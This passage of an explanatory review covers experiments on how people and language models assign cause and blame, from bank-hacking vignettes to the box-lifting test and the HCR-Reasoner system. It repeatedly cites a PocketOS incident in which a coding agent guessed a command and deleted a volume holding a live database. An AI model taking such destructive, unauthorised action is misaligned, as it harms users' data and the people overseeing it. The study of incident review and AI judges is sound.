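Study 3 swapped the roles of the human and the AI. An AI told Henry either to make money by hacking the bank or to make money however he chose, and Henry hacked the bank. Carro and Lagnado recruited 160 new people and compared their answers with those from Study 2. The table gives the causal ratings for each role. The Study 3 figures come from the paper's tables and differ slightly from those in its text (for example, 84.4 in the tables and 83.1 in the text).

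| Role in the story | Human in this role | AI in this role |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hack | 82.0 | 56.3 |
| Hacks because of that order | 84.4 | 62.2 |
| Asks only for money | 50.9 | 27.4 |
| Chooses to hack, and does it | 92.7 | 79.5 |

In every role, people rated a human as more of a cause than an AI, by 13 to 26 points. Within a single story, the AI could still get a higher rating than the human, as when it chose the crime and the user had only asked for money.

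Henry and the AI each got similar scores whether they ordered the hack or obeyed the order. Henry got 82.0 for giving the order and 84.4 for following it, while the AI got 56.3 and 62.2. Neither difference was statistically significant.

In both swapped stories, however, the AI wanted the money to launch its own political campaign, which some participants may have found hard to take seriously. People also know that they can ignore a chatbot, and this alone might explain why an AI that merely suggested making money got only 27.4.

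### Adding a developer

Study 4 added the company that built the AI to the chain. In the version where Henry ordered the hack, the developer's tests had shown that the system could identify banking infrastructure and suggest ways to attack it, but the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version with the harmless request, the developer had not done enough security testing. Henry also went grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised, although the developer expected users to watch it.

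Participants rated the developer a major cause in both versions, at 77.9 when it ignored its tests and 81.8 when it neglected them. Carro and Lagnado see this as evidence against a "responsibility gap", the idea that nobody may be answerable for what a sufficiently autonomous system does.

They also conclude that adding the developer lowered ratings of the user but not of the AI. In the harmless-request version, Henry's causal rating fell significantly, from 50.9 in Study 2 to 38.1 (p = 0.040), while the AI's fell from 79.5 to 73.3, which was not significant. These results alone don't show that the two drops differ, and a direct test found no significant difference between them. When Henry had ordered the hack, adding a developer did not lower his causal rating at all.

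Another problem with the comparison is that the stories in Study 2 mention Henry's political campaign, while those in Studies 1, 4 and 5 do not. This makes Study 1 a closer match for the later studies with the harmless request, as the table shows.

| Harmless-request story | Campaign mentioned? | Henry as cause | AI as cause | Developer as cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | No | 42.2 | 80.4 | – |
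| Study 2 | Yes | 50.9 | 79.5 | – |
| Study 4, with a developer | No | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |
| Study 5, with the AI in two parts | No | 25.0 | 68.7 (language model), 78.4 (acting tool) | – |

The evidence that a negligent developer reduces the user's causal responsibility is weak. Compared with Study 1, adding the developer lowered Henry's rating by 4.1 points, which chance could easily produce given the spread of the answers. The AI's rating fell by 7.1 points, which could also be chance. The samples also differ in age, averaging about 37 in the first two studies and 45 in the last three.

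### Describing one AI as two components

The scenario in Study 5 had no developer. The 160 participants read that AI agents typically consist of a language model, which interprets instructions and plans the steps, and an "agentic tool", which carries them out. In the scenario, the model planned how to fulfil Henry's request and directed the tool, which took users' credentials and transferred the money.

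When the request was harmless, Henry's causal rating was 25.0, about half of the 50.9 he got in Study 2. Unlike the developer result, this drop also appears in the comparison with Study 1, which is the better baseline. There the drop is 17 points, and a standard test on the published means and spreads gives a p-value of about 0.003. When Henry had ordered the hack, splitting the AI didn't lower his rating, which was 88.7, slightly higher than before.

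Carro and Lagnado report that splitting the AI also lowered its causal rating, but the figure they use for the divided AI, 68.7, is the rating for the language model alone. The tool that did the hacking got 78.4, almost the same as the undivided AI in Study 2. Their explanation for Henry's lower rating doesn't fit very well either. They compare it to earlier findings that people hold each agent less responsible when several agents' actions overdetermine an outcome, but the hack wasn't overdetermined, because it needed both the model and the tool.

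People who write incident logs have to make the same choice about how to describe an AI. For the PocketOS incident, they might write that "the agent" deleted the volume, or that Claude Opus 4.6 chose the command and Cursor sent it to Railway. The people who set the task and saved the token played the same part in either version, but if Study 5 carries over, readers of the second would see them as less of a cause. The but-for test and Chockler and Halpern's measure would give the same answer for both versions, since dividing the agent in two does not make any person's contribution less necessary.

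A company could reduce this problem by deciding how to list the components before anyone reviews the incident. Ideally, the list would divide the human side as finely as the technical side, with separate entries for whoever created the token, whoever saved it in the file and whoever wrote the agent's instructions. Reviewers should also avoid adding component scores together. The language model and the tool got 147 points between them, against 79.5 for the undivided AI, so the sum would almost double the AI's apparent role without any change in what it did.

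We can't tell from Study 5 exactly what lowered Henry's rating. The new text named two components and explained how agents work, and participants had a third party to rate. Any of these changes could have drawn attention away from him.

### What the experiments can and cannot separate

Carro and Lagnado think perceived autonomy explains much of the pattern. People attribute the outcome to the person who gave the orders if they see the AI as a tool that follows them, and to the AI if it makes the choice. The other possible explanations are closeness to the outcome, foreseeability, intention and norm violation.

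Closeness to the harm explains these ratings poorly. The AI acted last in all three versions of Study 2, yet its causal rating was 17 points lower when it was following an order. The developer was far from the theft and was still rated around 80. This agrees with Reuter and colleagues' finding that a broken rule matters more than who acted last. Closeness may matter more between parties of the same kind. Carro and Lagnado cite work by Cheung and colleagues (2024) in which, when both parties were human, people generally saw the one who carried out an instruction as the cause. In Study 5, participants likewise rated the tool above the language model when Henry had asked only for money. But they had also read that the tool acted "autonomously", which could explain that result instead.

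Study 4 gives some evidence against foreseeability as the main explanation. Participants rated the developer who had seen the test results as much better able to foresee the harm than the one who had neglected testing (80.8 versus 61.7), but not as more of a cause. The AI's causal rating was 19 points higher when the AI chose the hack than when Henry ordered it, but its foreseeability rating did not change significantly.

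Intention, norm violation and autonomy are much harder to separate. When Henry orders the hack instead of asking for money, he intends a crime, breaks the law and leaves the AI less to decide, so his rating should go up under all three explanations. The developer is the most useful case here because it broke a norm without wanting anyone to rob a bank. Its high ratings suggest that people can see someone as a major cause without thinking they intended the harm.

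Norm violation alone, without autonomy, could also explain much of Study 2. With the probabilities from the earlier example, Icard and colleagues' formula gives the AI a causal strength of 0.99 and Henry 0.19 if only the AI breaks a rule, and 0.91 each if both do. If the formula extends to chains, it correctly predicts that when Henry orders the hack, his rating rises a lot and the AI's falls.

The formula doesn't predict that participants would rate Henry 20 points higher than the AI when both are guilty. In Study 3 the gap was even larger when Henry followed the order. These gaps are the best evidence in the five experiments that people treat an AI differently because it is an AI. Carro and Lagnado's explanation, perceived autonomy, is plausible, but they did not ask participants how autonomous they thought each party was. Participants also rated an AI that chose its own goal no higher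 than one that chose only the means, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, measured perceived autonomy. In one of their studies, 602 people read about a two-member bank team that had made an error with loan applications, and used sliders to divide responsibility between an employee and a teammate. Participants assigned the employee about 12 more points out of 100 when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person. Differences in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for 5.3 of those points. However, participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have adjusted their autonomy ratings to fit.

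A better test would change how autonomous an AI seems while keeping everything else the same. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) describes an attempt at this, but the manipulation did not work. Participants' written answers suggested that a different factor mattered, namely whether they thought a machine could be blamed at all.

The but-for ratings in Study 4 are hard to reconcile with several of these theories. When Henry had ordered the hack, participants rated the likelihood of the hack at 58.8 without him and 23.8 without the AI. Yet they considered him much more of a cause than the AI (85.7 against 54.3). Perhaps they assumed that some other criminal would have used a system with such a dangerous ability. An AI judge that ranked causes only by how much they changed the probability of the outcome would disagree with these participants.

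### Are people harder on machines?

Earlier studies give conflicting answers. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found that people rated automated cars as more causal and more blameworthy than human drivers who made the same mistakes. Participants thought a mistake more likely when a machine was driving, so high expectations of the machines don't seem to be the reason.

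In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) found the opposite using a story about a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. When the pollution made people ill, participants blamed a robot less than a human or a company for using the fertiliser. They also blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when rain prevented the harm. Stuart and Kneer suggest that a real injury may make people look for a responsible human.

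*Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents* (Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado, 2025) tested a third setting, in which a therapist's patient later self-harmed. It found no difference in cause or blame between AI and human therapists, but participants judged the therapists' supervisors differently. They saw an uncaring human therapist as more of a cause than the supervisor, but rated an uncaring AI and its developer about equally as causes.

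Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, combined 12 studies in which participants interacted, or imagined interacting, with a machine or a human partner. Participants assigned less responsibility to machines than to humans, a medium-sized difference of about half a standard deviation. The difference was clear in the nine online studies with imagined partners. It was not significant in the three laboratory studies with real-time interaction, but three studies are too few to rule out a difference there.

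Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers compare. Participants in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) blamed a machine driver less when it shared control with a human than when machines filled both driving roles, although the machine behaved identically. How researchers ask about blame also matters. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes experiments by Minjoo Joo in which people who thought an AI had a humanlike mind blamed it more. They blamed the company less when they had to divide blame between the parties, but not when they rated each party separately. An incident form that divides blame into percentages could therefore produce a different result from one with a separate scale for each party.

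The type of wrongdoing may also matter. Qiao and colleagues cite research suggesting that people judge humans more by their intentions and machines more by outcomes, particularly in accidents. That would help explain why people judged the machine more harshly in car crashes and the human more harshly in a bank robbery. Carro and Lagnado tested only the robbery. The deletion at PocketOS was closer to a crash, since nobody involved seems to have wanted it. People might therefore judge that agent more harshly than the bank-hacking results suggest.

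## Language models given the psychologists' stories: MoCa and the box-lifting test

Researchers can test language models against people's answers to stories about pens, motion detectors and hacked banks. In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic comparison between models' answers and people's. They collected 144 causal stories from 20 psychology papers and asked 25 people for a yes-or-no answer to each. In one story, a merry-go-round horse can carry only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy, who isn't allowed on, climbs up anyway, and the horse breaks under their weight. People tend to say that Billy caused the horse to break.

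In 48 of the 144 stories, more than 60% of people said yes, and in 50 fewer than 40% did. People split fairly evenly on the other 46. Nie and colleagues therefore scored models on three answers: "yes", "no" and "ambiguous". A model matched people on a split story if its probability of answering yes was also close to 50%. Chat models had to pick one of the three labels directly.

GPT-4, the strongest model OpenAI then offered, agreed with people on 43.1% of the stories. The scoring is harsh, because even a model that matched every clear majority would have scored only 68% if it never answered "ambiguous". A model that answered no to everything would have scored 35%. Even on the 98 stories where people mostly agreed with each other, GPT-4 was only somewhat better than chance at telling the yes stories from the no stories (0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

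GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its score is weak evidence about the judges a company might use today. The study's analysis of why models and people disagreed has lasted better. Nie and colleagues asked four models to explain some of their mismatched answers on causal stories. The smallest model got the facts of the story wrong in eight cases out of ten, and GPT-4 in none. GPT-4 had apparently understood the stories but weighed the facts differently than people did.

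### How much each factor shifts the answer

Two experts labelled each story for six factors, including whether the event was normal, whether the norm was prescriptive or statistical, and whether the outcome needed all the events or only one. Nie and colleagues then measured how much each factor shifted the answers, using a quantity called the average marginal component effect. For normality it is

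effect = (average yes rate when the event is abnormal) − (average yes rate when it is normal)

The yes rate is the share of people who said yes or, for a model, the probability it gives to "yes". If the average yes rate were 70% for abnormal events and 45% for normal ones, the effect would be 0.25, or 25 percentage points.

That is about the size of the effect Nie and colleagues found in people. The effect was considerably larger in text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from late 2022. Several smaller models did not show it, perhaps because they could not identify which event had broken the norm.

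Models also differed in the kind of norm they responded to. People were more inclined to name an event as the cause when it broke a prescriptive norm, and GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude-v1 were similar. But text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT leaned strongly towards statistical norms. A judge with that tendency might name an agent's unusual but permitted command as the cause and overlook a forbidden one that agents run every day.

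The measure itself has a weakness. It averages over stories with different causal structures, so it can hide effects like the reversal that Icard and colleagues found. If both acts were needed in half the stories and either was enough in the other half, the opposite effects of a broken rule would average to a rise of about 0.65 points. A model that added 0.65 points for every broken rule would match people's average effect exactly without showing the reversal.

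### Later tests of the same kind

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a benchmark designed to be difficult for the models of early 2025, includes causal stories from the same literature. Models have to answer yes or no as most people would. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash got 45% of these questions right, slightly worse than chance. In one typical mistake, the model said that Alice caused the outcome, whereas people tend to say that Zoe did and Alice did not. The model's answer was correct by the but-for test, and was marked wrong only because the task was to predict what people would say.

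Telling the model how people judge can raise such scores. *Small Models Think Better When They Reflect Polycontexturally* (2026) does this for an older set of causal-judgment questions, using a prompt that states abnormal selection as a rule and then asks how the story fits it. A correct answer then shows that the model can apply the rule, but not whether it would have used it unprompted. Anyone who reads that an AI judge agrees with people should therefore check what its prompt contained, including on newer benchmarks such as HCR-Bench, from *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (2025).

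### The box-lifting test

Yes-or-no questions reveal little about how a model arrives at its answer. Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) used a numerical task in *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* so that they could compare the answers with exact formulas. In a fictional game show, two contestants try to lift a box together. Each contestant's force is their strength, from 1 to 10, multiplied by their effort, the fraction of that strength they use. They lift the box if their combined force is at least its weight.

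Xiang and colleagues gave 55 such scenarios to three OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4, and compared their answers with people's answers from an earlier study. The models rated from 0 to 10 how much blame each contestant deserved for a failed lift, or how much credit for a successful one. In every scenario the two contestants had the same strength, effort or force, which helps to show which of the three a judge uses to assign blame or credit.

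In one scenario, the box weighs 5. Contestants A and B both have strength 5, but A uses 20% of it and B uses 60%. Their forces are 1 and 3, so the lift fails. Seven rival formulas predict how much blame each of them gets:

1. **Force:** the less force a contestant produced, the more blame (10 − force).
2. **Strength:** the stronger the contestant, the more blame.
3. **Effort:** the less a contestant tried, the more blame (1 − effort).
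4. **Own potential:** the chance that the contestant would have saved the lift by trying harder.
5. **Partner's potential:** one minus the chance that the *partner* would have saved it by trying harder.
6. **Both potentials:** the average of formulas 4 and 5.
7. **Ensemble:** the average of formulas 3 and 6.

To find A's potential, we keep B's force at 3, so A has to supply 2, which takes an effort of 40%. The formula covers every effort level above A's actual 20%, in steps of one percentage point. Of these 80 levels, 61 are high enough, so A's potential is 61/80, or 0.76. B would have to supply 4, which takes an effort of 80%, and 21 of the 40 levels above B's actual effort are high enough, so B's potential is 0.53.

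Most of the formulas blame A more than B, so this scenario doesn't distinguish the formulas very well. In an invented example, C and D together fail to lift a box of weight 8. C has strength 10 and uses 30% of it, while D has strength 4 and uses 75%, so each produces a force of 3. C could have made the lift succeed by using half their strength, but D could not have done so even with all of theirs. The table gives the blame each formula predicts, scaled so that the maximum is 10.

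| Formula | A (held back) | B (tried harder) | C (strong, held back) | D (weak, tried hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | 9.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Strength | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| Effort | 8.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| Own potential | 7.6 | 5.3 | 7.3 | 0.0 |
| Partner's potential | 4.8 | 2.4 | 10.0 | 2.7 |
| Both potentials | 6.2 | 3.8 | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| Ensemble | 7.1 | 3.9 | 7.8 | 1.9 |

In scenarios like the second one, people gave more blame to the strong contestant who held back, while the models blamed both about equally. When the contestants made the same effort, people blamed them about equally, but the models gave more blame to the weaker one, who had produced less force.

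Across all scenarios, the ensemble formula fitted people's answers best, with a correlation of 0.92 for failures and 0.90 for successes. The force formula fitted each of the three models' answers best overall, with GPT-4's correlations at 0.71 for failures and 0.82 for successes. In a second experiment, which asked how large a bonus each contestant should get, people rewarded effort, while the models again rewarded force.

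### Why failures are more revealing than successes

The table compares each model's answers with the force formula and with people's answers.

| Model | Force formula, failures | People, failures | Force formula, successes | People, successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.35 | −0.11 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

GPT-4o-mini's answers were much like people's on successful lifts but unrelated to them on failed lifts, so a test with only successful lifts would have missed the difference.

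The formulas largely agree about successful lifts, so the evidence that these models track force comes mostly from failed ones. *Actual or counterfactual?*, a follow-up by the same team (Bigelow, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), gives the correlations for every formula. When lifts succeeded, GPT-4's answers correlated about equally with force (0.82), both potentials (0.80) and the ensemble (0.79), while GPT-4o's fitted both potentials (0.72) better than force (0.58). When lifts failed, GPT-4's answers correlated 0.71 with force and only 0.34 with the ensemble. The failures matter most here because every harm that an AI judge reviews is a failure of some sort.

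The follow-up tested ten models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. Larger models came closer to people on failures, but force still best explained the judgments of most of them. Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B had a correlation of −0.78 with the force formula on failures, so it gave *more* blame to the contestant who had contributed more. It may have taken "blamed for" to mean something like "involved in". All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, and the improvement with size is some reason to expect current models to do better.

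It isn't obvious that a judge should copy people here. Xiang and colleagues suggest that people value effort because it shows a willingness to help, which makes someone a better partner in future. It is unclear what effort would mean for software. Knowing what a contestant could have done seems much more useful to a reviewer. Suppose two automated monitors each caught three of an agent's errors before the agent caused damage. One could read every system but checked only a few, while the other checked everything it could see. A judge that tracked force would treat the two alike, although only the first could have prevented the damage.

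A related difference appears when models judge outcomes they helped produce. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) paired 800 agents running Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Each pair searched for food near a predator, and after every round each agent divided the credit or blame between itself and its partner. Both people and agents took more responsibility when they had chosen a riskier spot than their partner. This tendency was stronger after an attack than after a successful harvest in people, but weaker in the agents. The result comes from only one model, but it is another reason to be careful with an agent's own account of what went wrong.

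### Middle links in a chain

People and models also share some causal biases. In *Causal Strength Judgments in Humans and Large Language Models*, Keshmirian, Willig and colleagues asked 320 people in the UK and US how strongly one event causes another. In some versions, A led to C and C led to B. In others, C came first and had several effects. People judged C to be a stronger cause when it was the middle link of a chain, even though how C came about shouldn't change its power to produce B.

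Three language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, showed the same bias. Their answers were closer to people's at higher temperature settings, which make a model's output more random. Keshmirian and colleagues offer two possible explanations. People may see the middle cause, C, as the mechanism by which the first cause, A, works, and they prefer causes that look like mechanisms. Or the connection from A to C may seem to support the connection from C to B. Since language models learn from text, the result suggests that people could pass on this bias through language alone.

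Most steps in an agent's trajectory are middle links, like the search for a token at PocketOS. A judge with this bias might rate that search as a stronger cause than it would if the record began there. However, rating the strength of one link, as in the experiment, is a different task from choosing *the* cause of a loss.

Models don't share all of our biases. According to *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026), people who know that two causes are independent still tend to treat one as a sign of the other, but most of the models tested did not. The models also showed much stronger "explaining away" than people did, meaning that finding one cause of an event makes another seem less likely. This is sensible when either cause could have produced the event on its own. It would be a mistake at PocketOS, where finding the delete command is no reason to doubt that the token's permissions were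 also necessary.

### Responsibility and blame inside the model

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, looked inside language models for the factors people use to make these judgments. They first built a benchmark of 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame, some from classic psychology scenarios and others from real stories posted on Reddit.

In one scenario, a general orders an artillery strike on either of two abandoned buildings and lets a platoon leader choose. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning inside building A. The platoon leader knows but orders a soldier to hit A anyway. The soldier also knows about the workers, and the strike injures them. The model must rate each person's responsibility as high, medium, low or absent, and then rate their blame on the same scale.

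Yu and colleagues tested 32 models. The best, xAI's Grok-4.3, gave exactly the same answer as the human annotators 58% of the time. Most models matched the annotators' level of responsibility more often than their level of blame, but were better at ranking the characters by blame than by responsibility. Grok-4.3's score isn't comparable with GPT-4's 43.1% on MoCa, because the possible answers are different and Yu and colleagues kept only questions on which two psychology experts had given identical answers. Their benchmark therefore leaves out contested cases, which made up almost a third of MoCa.

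For the second part of the study, they used five small models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read five facts about a character from the model's internal activity just before it answered:

- whether the character meant to perform the action (intention)
- whether they acted freely (voluntariness)
- whether they knew or should have foreseen what would happen (foreknowledge)
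- whether they could have prevented it (controllability)
- whether they had a duty to prevent it (obligation)

In the larger of these models, the probes identified intention and obligation with close to 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so Yu and colleagues also altered the model's activity. For example, they pushed it slightly in the direction the probe associated with more obligation and checked whether the verdict became harsher, and pushed it the other way to see if the verdict became milder. To pass, a factor had to shift verdicts as intended in significantly more than half the questions, and a random push or one from a probe trained on scrambled labels could not be enough to explain the shifts. Intention and obligation passed in all five models, for both responsibility and blame, when the push came somewhat past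 the middle of the network.

This is good evidence that even small models use some of the considerations people use. Controllability had the fewest significant results, which fits the box-lifting test, where the models also gave too little weight to what someone could have done. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the resemblance may be a coincidence. A judge that neglected controllability would review an incident like PocketOS poorly, because much of the argument there is about who could have prevented the loss.

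### When things turn out badly

People judge the same kind of decision more harshly when it ends badly. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) tested this with a story about a physician who decides to go ahead with a heart operation, and *Twin-2K-500* (2025) repeated the experiment with a large sample. In one version, the risk of death is 8% and the operation succeeds. In the other, the risk is only 2%, which makes the decision better given what the physician knew, but the patient dies. On a scale from −3 to 3, people gave the decision an average rating of 1.66 after the success and 0.88 after the death.

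Psychologists call this outcome bias. Reviewers of agents are very exposed to it, because people usually order an incident review only when something has gone wrong. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested 11 current models for something close to it. Each model read the record of a run in which an agent had used one of two tools, then wrote a lesson for future runs. The log showed that one tool had worked 80–93% of the time and the other only 50–70%. In some runs, the agent had sensibly picked the better tool, which then failed by chance. A new session of the same model then had to choose a tool, given the lesson, the full log and the result of the last run.

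The models picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time when given a lesson written after such a chance failure, and 0.4% of the time when given an irrelevant note instead. The effect was much smaller when the log included a statement that failures were independent. Without that statement, the failure could reasonably be taken as a sign that the better tool had developed a fault, so not every switch was an error.

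Chance affected the next choice in six of the models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but any effect was small in the three Claude and two GPT models. An extra instruction to judge the decision only by what the agent knew beforehand reduced the overall rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instruction for successes and failures, with the option to recommend no change, reduced it to 3.1%.

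Nakayashiki measured a later choice of tool and did not ask the models to rate blame or causation. He cites more direct evidence from a study that repeated an experiment on hindsight and legal responsibility with language models and found much larger effects than in people. The clearest test of an AI judge would use two versions of the PocketOS record that are identical up to the delete command. In one, the volume turns out to hold the live database, and in the other it holds only test data. The agent's guess is equally careless in both, so the judge should criticise it equally.

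Hiding the outcome from the judge altogether would be a mistake, because what happened later is evidence about what caused what. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) compares how a judge ranked the actions in 167 trajectories as it saw more of what came afterwards. In a task that involved putting a heated mug in a cabinet, the judge recognised how heating the mug depended on the earlier steps only after seeing the full trajectory. But knowing the outcome biases the judge when the question is whether a decision was reasonable at the time. A company could have its judge answer that question first, from the record up to the decision, and only then reveal the rest.

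The request to the judge would also have to be worded carefully. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), AI judges could inspect an agent's work directly before deciding whether it had succeeded. When someone who had "only skimmed" the work casually remarked that the agent might have failed, the judges reversed about one in ten of their correct verdicts. They still collected the right evidence, but they reinterpreted it to fit the hint. A prompt that asks "at which step did the agent cause the harm?" contains a much stronger hint, because it assumes that the agent caused the harm.

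### The same verdict for different reasons

An AI judge can agree with people on average and still respond to different facts. *Judge AI* (2026) gives an example from law, based on earlier experiments with federal judges. Language models decided the cases much as the human judges did, except that sympathy for a party, which was legally irrelevant, influenced only the humans. Most people would probably prefer the models' approach in this case. In the box-lifting test, however, people's attention to what each contestant could have done seems worth copying. A single agreement score would count both differences against the model.

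Agreement about responsibility also doesn't guarantee agreement about what to do next. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) compared models' and people's judgments of whether patients with harmful habits were responsible for their behaviour, and found no significant difference. But the models did not act on that assessment when deciding on the patients' treatment. Individual models also tended to give the same answer in most trials. Such a model would give the same verdict nearly every time on a story that divides people evenly, so a company that ran it ten times and got ten identical answers might mistake a contested case for a clear one.

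Some influences on a verdict are indefensible. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) changed only the gender of the people in stories about personal conflicts. All four models were more likely to find the narrator at fault when the other party was a woman. In GPT-5 mini the odds rose about ninefold, which would turn a 10% chance of a guilty verdict into roughly 50%. The models were also more lenient when the narrator was a woman, so in a balanced set of stories the two effects could partly cancel out and leave the overall rate of guilty verdicts looking normal. They show up only when someone compares two versions of the same story. A company could run the same test on its incident records by changing only the name of the agent's developer, which should not affect the verdict.

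## HCR-Reasoner: a proposed judge that picks causes as people do

Better instructions can sometimes bring a model's answers closer to people's. *HCR-Reasoner* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to do this. The system uses formal tests of causation to discard events that made no difference, then uses psychological findings about norms and intentions to decide which of the remaining events people would call a cause. The team first published the work in May 2025 as *AC-REASON*, then revised and renamed it in October.

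### From a story to a verdict

One of the team's examples is set in a factory. Janet works in maintenance, and oiling the machines is her job. Kate, who works in human resources, knows how to oil them too, but it isn't her responsibility, even when Janet fails to do it. One day Janet forgets to oil an important machine. Kate notices but doesn't oil it either, and it breaks down a few days later. Did Kate's failure to oil the machine cause the breakdown?

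In the first stage, a language model lists the candidate causes and the outcome. It also records whether each event happened, the order of the events, and which one the question is about. The candidates should be as small as possible and should not overlap. In this case, the candidates are Janet's omission and Kate's.

In the second stage, the model answers five yes-or-no questions about each candidate:

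1. Was it sufficient, so that the outcome would have followed whatever the other candidates had been?
2. Was it necessary, as in the but-for test?
3. Was it an actual cause, on a rough version of the Halpern-Pearl definition?
4. Did it break a norm? This covers laws, policies, morals, what usually happens and the proper functioning of a machine.
5. Did someone do it knowingly, when a bad outcome was foreseeable?

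Either woman could have saved the machine by oiling it, so each omission was necessary but not sufficient. Both omissions were actual causes. Only Janet broke a norm, and only Kate acted knowingly.

The third stage applies fixed rules to these answers.

- An event that was both sufficient and necessary is a cause.
- An event that was neither sufficient nor an actual cause is not a cause.
- If the event was sufficient but not necessary, something else would also have been enough. The earliest such event is the cause. If they happened together, the model compares them by norms and intentions.
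- If the event was an actual cause but not sufficient, other events were needed too. It counts as a cause if it broke a norm or someone did it knowingly. Otherwise it counts only if it came before the others.

The last rule applies to Kate's omission and gives the answer yes because she knew. It also gives yes for Janet, because she broke a norm. The system answers one yes-or-no question at a time and never ranks the causes it accepts, so it doesn't really pick a single cause.

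This would matter at PocketOS, where the deletion needed several factors and none was sufficient on its own. All of them would fall under the last rule, so the verdicts would depend mostly on which factors the model classified as breaking a norm. The agent's guess would qualify, but the credential mismatch might too, as a machine not functioning properly, and hardly anyone would call the mismatch the cause of the lost data.

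### What the benchmark measures

To test the system, Zhang and colleagues built HCR-Bench, a benchmark of 1,093 cases. They started from 187 causal-judgment questions in BIG-Bench Hard, an older collection of difficult tasks, and kept 133 after removing flawed and irrelevant ones. They added 30 by changing which event a question asked about. OpenAI's GPT-4o produced the rest by moving existing stories to new settings, and the team checked the results with automated tests and human reviewers.

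About 85% of the cases are therefore rewritten stories that keep the original stories' answers. Those answers are valid only if the rewriting keeps everything that affects people's judgment. In one original, a machine short-circuits when two wires touch a battery, and only the black wire is supposed to touch it. The recorded answer is that the black wire did not cause the short circuit. GPT-4o turned the wires into two greenhouse valves, one for daily use and one for emergencies, and the recorded answer is again that the daily valve was not a cause. But the new story says that both valves were "mistakenly left open", so the daily valve now seems to depart from a norm too, and people might well judge it differently.

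The table shows the percentage of correct answers with a plain prompt and with the system. The BIG-Bench Hard figures come from the October revision and are averages of ten runs on the benchmark's 141 questions about causation. The HCR-Bench figures come from the May version, which uses the benchmark's earlier name, AC-Bench.

| Model | BIG-Bench Hard, plain | BIG-Bench Hard, with system | HCR-Bench, plain | HCR-Bench, with system |
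|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 62.5 | 74.6 | 63.8 | 71.8 |
| GPT-4o | 54.9 | 70.5 | 58.7 | 68.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.2 | 72.6 | 63.7 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.9 | 71.6 | 64.9 | 67.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 65.3 | 70.1 | 62.7 | 64.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.5 | 69.9 | 63.5 | 67.6 |

Every model improved, though by as little as two points on HCR-Bench, where answering yes to every question would score 53.8%. Telling the models to think step by step changed their HCR-Bench scores by less than three points in either direction. On the BIG-Bench Hard questions, the same instruction raised GPT-4o from 54.9% to 62.0%, but it did little for the other models or lowered their scores. All these models are now old, and a current one might need less help.

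Zhang and colleagues also added the stages one at a time. GPT-4 scored 62.3% on HCR-Bench when it only listed the events first, slightly worse than with the plain prompt. It scored 64.3% when it also answered the five questions but drew its own conclusion, and 71.8% when the conclusion came from the fixed rules instead. Without the rules, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell by almost 10 points, while Qwen2.5-72B did marginally better. Two models trained to reason at length before answering gained the most. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 57.1% to 69.7% and QwQ-32B from 55.0% to 67.2%.

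For most models, then, the benefit came mainly from the rules, which describe how people weigh the facts, so there is reason to doubt that HCR-Reasoner makes models better at working out what led to what. The comparison also somewhat favours HCR-Reasoner, because the plain prompt calls each question a "logic-based causal judgment problem" and never mentions that norms and intentions count. Adding a sentence to that prompt about how people judge might have produced part of the gain.

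### Where errors enter

The models did worst on the system's formal tests. In the May version, seven models answered the norm question correctly 86–89% of the time, but they were right about whether an event was an actual cause only 64–78% of the time, and about the ordinary but-for test 60–83% of the time. The system uses the events it extracts as the variables in the Halpern-Pearl definition, but it never writes the equations that connect them. Instead it paraphrases the definition in a sentence and asks the model for a yes or no. The test stories were also short, averaging 163 words and 2.4 candidate causes, while an agent's trajectory may have hundreds of steps.

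Mistakes about norms are rarer but affect the final answer more. Zhang and colleagues estimate that correctly identifying broken norms raised GPT-4o's chance of a correct final answer by 49 percentage points, compared with 26 for correctly judging sufficiency.

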